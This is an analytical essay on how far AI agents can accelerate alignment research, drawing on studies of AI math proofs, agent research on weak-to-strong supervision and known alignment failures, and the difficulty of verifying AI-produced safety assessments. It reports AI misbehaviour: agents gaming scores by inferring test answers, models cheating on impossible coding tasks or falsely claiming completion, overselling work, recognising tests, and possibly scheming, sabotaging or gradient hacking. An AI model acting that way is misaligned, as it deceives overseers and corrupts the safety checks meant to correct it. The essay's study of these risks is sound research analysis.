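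Mathematicians had often said that the hypothesis was waiting for new ideas. Yet one idea that Alpöge credits to Claude was to choose the length of a chain of "theta lifts", an established technique. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Ana Caraiani called the proof in many ways a victory of human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built. So some problems that seem to need a new framework may only need more work within existing ones than any person could do. If alignment is such a problem, Soares's first premise is wrong. But Claude could draw on more than a century of relevant concepts, and alignment research has nothing comparable.

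OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about one in eleven. An OpenAI spokesperson said nearly every result came from one agent with one instruction, though some took several tries, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. By contrast, the 10,000 or so agents behind September's Navier–Stokes proof ran for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they worked for a combined century in under four days. In the October release, the parallel labor went mostly into attempting many problems at once.

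OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes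 does not match the written paper, although Hansen thinks the code contains a solution.

It is less clear whether any of this produced new concepts. OpenAI writes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its May disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, has already inspired further work. Several mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed some of the 4,000 problems, because a few are very specific or run against what experts believed. OpenAI has not answered a journalist's question about this. The suspicion matters because choosing good questions is much closer to forming concepts than answering them is. However, Fournier-Facio, a mathematician, told Scientific American that one of OpenAI's August results followed two recent human papers, so people had not been stuck.

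Understanding has also fallen behind. OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture removed technical obstacles from the number theorist Dongryul Kim's work, but Kim doubts that anyone understands the proof. Alpöge admits in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he has not mastered much of the mathematics around his own proof. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that the mere rumor of someone working on a problem can now set off an AI effort that solves it before the original project has reached its full potential. Mathematicians often find new concepts while working on a hard problem for a long time, so faster answers could leave them with fewer concepts.

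### From proofs to alignment

Mathematicians had agreed on the exact wording of the Riemann Hypothesis long before anyone proved it. Alignment theorists have few such statements to prove. They must first choose a definition of, say, a goal, and then someone has to show that the definition fits a real neural network. Soares's side accepts that a proof cannot settle whether a particular system is aligned, although theorems about more abstract questions could help. The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence that AI can cut the time from a precise statement to a proof from decades to weeks, but much weaker evidence that AI can speed up choosing the statement.

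Faster proofs could still help researchers choose concepts, because concepts and proofs develop together. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described how mathematicians refined their idea of a polyhedron by finding counterexamples to a theorem about polyhedra, then revising the definition or the theorem. A theorist who can find out in three hours what follows from a definition could go through many rounds of this in a year. Her pace would then depend on how quickly she can tell whether a definition captures what she meant.

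### Agents with open research questions

AI agents have done much worse when nobody can write down the target. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was how to detect when data in tables have drifted from what a model expects. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and credits for renting chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

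The agents began well, with hypotheses resembling the authors' own early ideas. The persona agent then planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after tests on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated. When AI reviewers rejected their drafts, they added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started over. They left more than half of their model budgets unspent, and Kirgis and colleagues suspect that several more weeks would not have changed the approach. Developing a new framework first requires abandoning a bad framing, so more calendar time does little for an agent that won't do that.

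Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Some of the study's leaders publicly doubt that runaway AI self-improvement is near, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A second run of the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in most of the same ways, but stronger models have come out since.

Some of those newer models now beat experts at a narrower skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well a model chooses experiments after somebody else has chosen the problem. The model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries them out on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Each run gets up to 40 hours of chip time. The baseline for each of the eight tasks is the best attempt by a human expert, from a pool of 24 experts with at least two per task. A model that matches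 the expert's score in half the chip time has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The experiments run one after another, so better judgement shortens this kind of serial work, by more than half at a multiplier of 2.3.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 of the AI submissions by how new their ideas were, and none had a component that was missing from the existing literature. They also found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything in these tasks either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little. The tasks also don't test the choice of problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54.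 The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had known the scoring method. Still, hiding the scoring method brings the tasks closest to conceptual research, where people have to work out for themselves what counts as progress.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests the ability to choose research directions in AI safety. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored much higher than the other. Other researchers' scores favor the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance, though each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points. Before the discussions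 and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. Some of the disagreement came from misreading, but much of it was about which techniques would work. Disagreement of that second kind is what one would expect in a field without a shared framework, and it supports Soares's first premise better than any of his historical examples do.

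## Running experiments in sequence and side by side

Researchers who disagree about whether a technique will make a model safer can often settle the question by trying the technique. How long that takes depends on how many of the trials have to run one after another.

Many experiments don't depend on each other's results, so they can run side by side. Suppose a team has a training method that seems to make a model more honest. To see which part of the method produces the effect, the team runs ablations, which are training runs that each leave one part out. It repeats every run with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's chance elements, in case the gain was luck. It then tests the trained models on thousands of red-teaming cases, which are prompts meant to provoke bad behavior. No ablation, seed or test case depends on another, so with enough chips the team can start all the training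 runs at once and, when they finish, spread the test cases over as many copies of the models as it likes.

Other steps have to wait because they need something that doesn't exist yet. Training adjusts a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) in many small steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced. More chips let each step average over more data, which reduces the number of steps, but only up to a point. Nobody can red-team a model before its training ends, or study how next year's model deceives its users before that model exists.

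A team waiting to run a follow-up experiment has everything it needs to run one, but doesn't know which one to run until it sees the first result. It can try to guess the result and go ahead, whereas a team waiting for a model has nothing to work on.

### A project with five rounds

Suppose a team wants to learn why a model that is honest in short tests starts to deceive people in long tasks. The researchers expect to need five rounds of experiments, each designed from the results of the one before. A round has 12 training runs (four ablations with three seeds each), and each run takes four days. The team has chips for three runs at a time, so the training takes 16 days. Red-teaming the 12 models takes two more days on the same chips, and the researchers then take two days to interpret the results and design the next round. Each round takes 20 days, so the project takes 100.

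| Resources | One round | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for three runs at a time | 20 days | 100 days |
| Unlimited chips | 6 days | 30 days |
| Unlimited chips, thinking 10 times as fast | 4.2 days | 21 days |
| Unlimited chips, infinitely fast thinking | 4 days | 20 days |

Unlimited chips let all 12 runs happen at once and cut the red-teaming to minutes, which saves 70 of the 100 days. Faster thinking saves up to ten more. The remaining 20 days go to five training runs that have to happen one after another, which is the serial depth that Trammell describes.

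The team could also run possible follow-ups before it knows which one it needs. Suppose it can list ten follow-ups that it might want after any round. It could run the first round together with all ten versions of the second, then ignore nine of them. If it did the same for the third and fourth rounds and ran the fifth alone, it would need three waves of six days instead of five, or 18 days at ordinary thinking speed, but it would run 23 rounds of experiments instead of five. Running every possible version of all five rounds at once would take six days and 11,111 rounds of experiments, because the number of versions grows tenfold with each round.

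Many AI workers are useful for designing ten possible follow-ups to run alongside the first round of experiments. But this helps only if the right follow-up is among the ten, and after a surprising result it probably isn't. It also fails when the second round has to continue training a model that the first round produces.

Studying small models is a cheaper way to save time, because each run takes minutes or hours. Both of the main tests of AI agents on alignment problems used small models.

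### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, reported what happened when AI agents worked on an open alignment problem whose results can be scored. The problem is how a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Anthropic explains that the weak model stands in for humans, and the strong one for the much smarter systems that humans may one day have to oversee.

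The weak model had half a billion parameters (another word for weights, which give a rough measure of a model's size), and the strong one had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The weak model labels the training examples and makes many mistakes. The strong model has to learn the task without seeing the correct labels. The score is the performance gap recovered:

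PGR = (P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak).

P is the strong model's performance with the method under test, P_weak is the weak model's performance, and P_strong is the strong model's performance when trained on the correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would with correct labels.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each in its own isolated workspace, and shared findings and code through a forum. Within five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

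Small models made this speed possible. One fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model) took less than two hours. The 800 hours averaged about 89 per agent, enough for more than 40 runs in a row. If each run had taken four days, as in the five-round project, each agent would have finished only one in the five days.

Wen and colleagues write that thousands of parallel agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they report results only for teams of nine. A six-hour project would have time for only a few such runs in sequence, however many agents took part. It would have to rely on running many experiments at once, whereas the nine agents could learn from days of earlier results.

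Some of Wen and colleagues' other findings suggest that learning from earlier results matters. During development, they tried having Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, so that more of the work could run in parallel, and the agents did much worse. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and agents committed to them used up computing that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow than without one. Without one, they tended to run a quick test that used little computing, and ran full training only if the idea passed. Wen and colleagues didn't confirm these patterns at full scale.

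A team of nine agents improved faster and ended with a higher score when people gave each agent its own loosely described research direction. Without assigned directions, the agents, all copies of one model, soon crowded into a few approaches.

The best method transferred to new data, though unevenly. Wen and colleagues applied it to two other tasks, judging whether math and coding solutions were correct, and allowed themselves to adjust its settings but not its design. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still twice the human baseline. Another of the agents' methods worked on math but failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much weaker for code.

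The team tried one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task, on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's own judgements badly, since they tried only one simple way of doing it. They do not report a similar trial of the method that reached 0.97. The five days therefore produced a very good method for two small models, and testing whether it helps a large one is further work that could not start until the method existed.

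The agents also raised their scores with tricks none of the researchers had predicted, such as working out correct test answers from repeated submissions, so a high score alone doesn't show that a method works.

### Ten failures with known benchmarks

Chen and colleagues' study of ten known failures gives a fuller picture of how such agents spend their time. For each failure, agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers hid another benchmark to test whether a method had changed the model's behavior more broadly. For each visible benchmark, they measured what fraction of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, math or ability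 to follow instructions.

Four agents first wrote a shared literature survey. Five others then worked side by side for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving. In each round, an agent proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, received a score and posted it for the others.

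The five agents produced about 150 scored methods per failure, or roughly 30 rounds each. Over 48 hours, a round lasted at most about 96 minutes, and training took about a third of that. Even if the agents had thought infinitely fast, each would still have needed around 15 hours to run its training in sequence.

The scores rose on all ten failures, and for each one the leading method also beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then ran audits in which an AI system plays out scenarios with the model and tries to make it misbehave. The treated models did better on almost every failure at each conversation length. In a separate test, 12 agents worked for a week on a model with 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten failures together.

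For the human comparison, the 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented every idea and trained each with three seeds. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the company pays its human researchers $150 an hour.

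But the humans had only one attempt and couldn't see how an idea scored or revise it, while the agents learned over many rounds. The result may reflect iteration as much as the difference between AI and people. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't call the result a direct comparison. They take it as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find many promising methods, and people refine them.

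In a second, fairer comparison, they ran 30 searches that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, so agents seem not to need a human to choose the direction on problems with good benchmarks. Variety mattered less here than in the weak-to-strong study. Across the ten failures, agents that explored more widely did not score higher, and 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic approach. This is possibly because the literature already contained a good approach to flattery, whereas the weak-to-strong agents had to get far beyond the published methods.

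Chen and colleagues list several limits of their study. They relied on public benchmarks and automated audits, which are only proxies for how a model will behave in use. They checked for lost ability in only three areas, so the methods may have done damage elsewhere. The 28 researchers may not represent the strongest people in the field, and researchers at leading companies have more time and resources to develop an idea. The study also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on other tasks. For a real model, that test is on the critical path, because a developer who trains the model further after a fix must finish that training before checking whether the fix held.

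They also expect this kind of progress to slow down. Agents can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour on one chip. Harder failures may show up only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. If a round took four days, 30 rounds would take four months. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict whether an idea will work before anyone runs the experiment, so that agents save the long runs for the most promising ideas.

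### How far labor can replace computing power

Longer runs on larger models also need more chips, and when chips are scarce, even independent experiments have to queue. Researchers can economize by choosing experiments more carefully or by testing on small models first. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this can go. They describe research effort F as a combination of research compute K and labor L:

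F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The weight γ reflects the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling no matter how much labor is added, and if σ is 0, adding labor without adding compute does not increase F at all.

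Nobody can observe F, so Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what companies buy. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wants to do. It follows that

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant,

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers, so σ should show up in how strongly companies shifted toward compute. With data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all, they estimated σ at 2.58. On this estimate, labor replaces compute easily.

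They then assumed instead that what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the leading models that a company can afford. These experiments get more expensive as the models grow, and their price has risen faster than wages. Under this assumption, the same data gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor can hardly replace compute at all.

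These estimates differ widely. Suppose compute stays fixed, labor increases a hundredfold and both inputs carry equal weight. Research effort then rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58 and not at all if σ is 0.

The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant over time, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of their second equation, which helps explain why that equation fits the data so closely. They estimated many of the wages from job postings and similar sources. The first estimate is also unstable, falling to 1.49 when the data start in 2020 and to 0.89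 with a different way of pricing compute. The 0.89 estimate would put a ceiling on what labor alone can do.

How much compute limits alignment research depends heavily on whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones. Whitfill and Wu include a term for this because a company that can learn from models a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many experiments. Chen and colleagues' methods still worked on models several times larger, and each trial needed only one chip, so compute would barely limit agents on problems of that kind. However, the method that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 did not hold up. Where a failure appears only in the largest models, an alignment experiment could need as much compute as a capabilities experiment at the same scale.

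### Learning one model generation at a time

Researchers can't study a model that nobody knows how to build yet, even with unlimited compute. Some researchers therefore think that alignment lessons come one generation of models at a time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

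Chen and colleagues similarly argue that some failures are so minor in today's models that nobody has built a benchmark for them, yet could become dangerous in a more capable successor. Until someone notices such a failure and finds a way to measure it, agents have nothing to optimize. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a possible example. Enough reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world could favor models that seek resources and power, since these help with almost any goal. Researchers can look for this effect only in models that have had such training.

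If three lessons each take a generation to appear and six months to understand, learning them in sequence takes at least 18 months. Releasing models more often does not shorten this, because the next model then arrives before researchers have understood the last one. AI labor might shorten the six months. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best raised Opus's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Once a stronger model exists, a weaker one can thus help align it in days, at least for failures that people have already identified and know how to measure.

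Some reply that current models already contain most of what researchers need. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* grants that building AI in order to study it made somewhat more sense in 2015, but says there is now enough material to occupy researchers for decades. Amodei likewise calls current models an almost endless "gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for interpretability (research on what happens inside models) and longer testing. If they are right, the field can make progress now without a new generation of models, and a slowdown would do little to hold it back.

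Researchers can also create some failures on purpose. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes work on "model organisms", artificial settings in which misalignment is easy to study, much as biologists use fruit flies. This saves some of the time spent waiting for failures to appear, though a planted failure may differ from one that emerges by itself. The same article quotes the researcher Garriga-Alonso, who thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each mistake, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. His optimism depends on progress staying smooth, and lessons from earlier generations would be least useful at the jump in abilities that Soares expects.

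So the reply is convincing about the amount of work available today, but it doesn't show that the last lessons are visible in today's models. Chen and colleagues propose narrowing the gap by training a model to predict the failures of generation N + 1 from what researchers know at generation N. The examples would come from past generations, but there have been few of these, and new ones arrive only as fast as developers build models.

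Developers could also lengthen the interval between generations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a significantly more capable model may not help improve its successors. Anthropic has said it will experiment with 14 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with high uncertainty. Lifland supports the idea but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up safety research. Sixty days would allow thirty of Chen and colleagues' 48-hour searches in sequence, but only ten rounds of a six-day experiment.

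## Checking whether a result is right

After an experiment, someone has to interpret the result. If a new training method halves the rate at which a model lies on a benchmark, the model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognize the benchmark. Finding out which can take an hour or several years, depending on what evidence is needed and whether anyone can safely collect it.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

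In 2024 Jan Leike sorted research tasks along a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, so experts agree on whether someone has done it. Proving a theorem and writing a program to pass a set of tests are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and experts may disagree about the same piece of work. An example is deciding what a paper implies for the safety of next year's models.

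Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a shape in a photograph a bus, but people recognize buses reliably, so a developer can train a model on their answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, is about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Asking more people doesn't help with these tasks, because they make the same mistake.

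Alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research because it studies behavior that researchers can't test directly. A developer who wants a model to write better code can count how many of its programs work. An alignment researcher wants to know how a powerful model will behave when it has a real chance to do serious harm, but she can't give it that chance. She has to measure proxies, such as the model's answers to questions designed to elicit lies, or the behavior of deliberately misaligned weaker models. Even if each measurement is crisp, judging what it implies about the behavior she cares about is a fuzzy task.

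Carlsmith points out that people take such steps all the time. For example, someone who knows Bob well can be confident that he won't stab them before they hand him a butcher knife. The step is riskier with a capable AI, which might behave well only because it knows people are testing it, and Carlsmith agrees that this is a crucial problem.

Work that looks crisp can also depend on fuzzy judgements. An agent that red-teams a model has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build each scenario and how to read the transcripts. For now, people still set the targets and decide what the results mean overall. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of this and eventually to invent the metrics themselves, while people act like a funding body that reads reports on its grants. A flaw in one of those metrics would then affect all the work that optimizes for it.

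Benchmarks overstate how well agents handle such work. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that tests of how long a task AI can complete leave out most fuzzy tasks because they are hard to grade. This is consistent with agents scoring high on known alignment failures while their papers on open questions were rejected.

### How a chain of assessments can go wrong

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each agent helps to assess its successor. They argue that the agents and their human colleagues could produce an assessment that looks convincing and is wrong. The plan could also fail because an agent sabotages the research or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, but they set these cases aside. In the second case, the developer at least knows about the problem and can wait.

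The assessment of each new agent has to be calibrated, so that of a hundred agents estimated to have a 1% chance of scheming, about one is a schemer. Because the new agent will join the research, the developer also needs to know how likely it is that people can judge its work well enough to assess the agent after it. An overconfident assessment therefore affects every later round. If each assessment independently had a 2% chance of being badly wrong, the chance of at least one bad assessment in ten rounds would be about 18%.

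The plan assumes that each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before it, so that each can do the research its successor needs. Smaller gaps make each assessment easier but lengthen the chain.

A single piece of research can contain errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests of their models, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that current AIs often oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check. People still catch many of these errors without much trouble. Combining many pieces of research into one judgement can also introduce errors, even if each piece is sound on its own.

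### Ten papers that share an assumption

Suppose Agent N has written ten papers, each with a different experiment suggesting that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. Each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong, and one correct paper would establish the conclusion. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose all ten papers rest on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of the persona selection model, the theory that an AI assistant acts out a character the model learned from human writing. If the assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and every paper fails when it is false, then all ten papers are wrong at least 5% of the time. That is 500 million times the first figure. Ninety more papers on the same assumption would not bring the risk below 5%.

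One more paper that doesn't need the assumption would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, if it has a 10% chance of being wrong independently of the others. Testing the assumption would also help. If a test catches a false assumption 80% of the time and never rejects a true one, passing it lowers the chance that the assumption is false from 5% to about 1%.

Most correlations are less extreme than this, and a standard formula in statistics shows their effect. Suppose researchers average n equally good estimates, and each pair of estimates has correlation ρ. The average is then as accurate as the average of

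n_eff = 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

independent estimates. This is Amdahl's law again, with the correlation in place of the serial share. If ρ is 0.2, ten estimates are worth 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number of them is worth more than five. Correlation limits how much evidence parallel labor can produce, much as serial work limits how much time it can save.

In practice, nobody knows the correlation or the true value of the 5% figure. Correlation can arise because copies of one model share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and the whole field shares methods. It can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to influence its own training from the inside, which researchers call gradient hacking, every paper that assumed it couldn't do this fails at once. Comparing papers two at a time may also miss dependence, since a group of papers can be jointly dependent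 even when no two of them are correlated.

A developer could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Engineers who argue for the safety of other complex systems sometimes map the dependencies in their evidence with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how the probability of one claim depends on others. Such a network can include a shared assumption only if somebody has thought of it.

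### Why mistakes by AI may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss more errors in research by AI than in research by humans. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest. After enough of this training, a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the work is right.

Models also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. An agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Models can sometimes recognize an author from subtle clues in a text, so they could also recognize a test from details that no human reviewer would check. Agents produce far more research than people do, which puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly. And some arguments about superintelligence may depend on concepts that people can't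 understand, however much time they have.

All of this is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't compare error rates in human and AI research that has passed review, and they say only that AI research "could" contain more errors. Some differences between human and AI research favor AI. An agent can keep a full log of its work, and a second agent can use the log to repeat a computer experiment far more easily than one human lab can repeat another's study.

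### Correction by iteration

Bowkis and colleagues argue that science doesn't need every judgement to be right, as long as researchers keep testing one another's ideas and revising them. Their example is the aether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of it and found none, and in 1905 Einstein's special relativity made it unnecessary. Correction works less well where ideas are hard to test, as in psychology.

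Iteration takes time because each round builds on the failures of the one before, and it requires those failures to be survivable. Physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without hurting anybody. A developer who trusts an overconfident assessment may learn of the mistake only after deploying a misaligned agent, which Bowkis and colleagues think could be catastrophic. They conclude that agents have to make the hardest judgements well the first time.

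Iteration has worked on the models that exist so far. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike says he grew nervous in early 2025, as companies trained models with more and more reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates. Anthropic tracked the problem with automated audits like those Chen and colleagues used. Sonnet 4.5 did much better on these audits in September than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Leike credits fairly simple changes to the training data and now thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable".

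In this case the failures were visible and did little lasting damage, and three rounds of models took six months. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models do. The audits are the best measure his team has, but he describes them as very imperfect. Some models notice when they are being tested, though he thinks this awareness explains only a small part of the improvement.

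His answer to the harder case is the alignment MVP, a model about as good as people are at alignment research. People can read its work because this is their own field. This is a good reply to the worry about arguments that nobody can follow, but it is weaker against shared errors, because human experts are unreliable judges of alignment research, as the disagreements in Baig and colleagues' study showed.

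A reader made a similar objection in a comment under Leike's post, arguing that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticize one another, and that a field that ran on one model or a few closely related ones would lose this. The reader added that an agent makes small fuzzy choices at every step, such as what to plot and which patterns to report, so nobody can pick out the fuzzy part of its work and check only that.

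Leike agrees that hard fuzzy tasks remain a problem. His team worked on them for much of 2025, made little progress and isn't sure why. He proposes making more alignment research measurable, and having models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results. He says that decisions requiring taste take up very little of his team's time, so automating the engineering would help enormously. By Amdahl's law, though, if taste is 5% of the work and nobody can speed it up, research can go at most 20 times as fast. In a later post on X about the weak-to-strong agents, Leike wrote that most alignment research is "not very crisp". His team gave the agents that problem because progress on it could let them work on fuzzier ones.

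### What people can evaluate

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Carlsmith gives the example of prime factors. Finding the two primes whose product is 4,112,783 takes a while by hand, but anyone can multiply 2,027 by 2,029 in a minute and confirm the answer, even if it came from a hostile superintelligence. Few alignment results are this easy to check, so Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it.

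Some work aims to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model flatters its users. Other work resembles ordinary science, where people judge an idea by running experiments or checking the mathematics. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in this second group and thinks it has advantages over biology, because researchers can inspect and change every part of a neural network and run experiments at computer speed. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy. It includes much of the work on threat models and overall strategy, and part of any safety assessment. People have a poor record of reaching agreement in such fields.

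The method of evaluation determines how research is classified, however original the idea behind it. General relativity is Soares's example of slow conceptual work, but Carlsmith counts it as ordinary science because it made predictions that people could test. Einstein could check at once that the theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers had to wait for a total solar eclipse to measure how the Sun bends starlight. They did so in 1919, more than three years after he had finished the equations.

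Carlsmith would automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. For instance, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which methods help people find them. Both experiments have known answers, so agents could run many at once.

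He also expects help from outside the field. Companies want AI to find drugs and plan business strategies, and they can't easily grade this work either, so they will pay for better ways of evaluating it. But he thinks this help has limits, partly because a flawed safety assessment might allow a catastrophe, which is far worse than the money lost to a flawed business plan. Companies might also automate AI research long before biology, and by the time they had solved the evaluation problem, AI could be far more powerful and the time for alignment research mostly gone. Their solutions may not transfer to alignment either, since a company eventually finds out whether a strategy made money.

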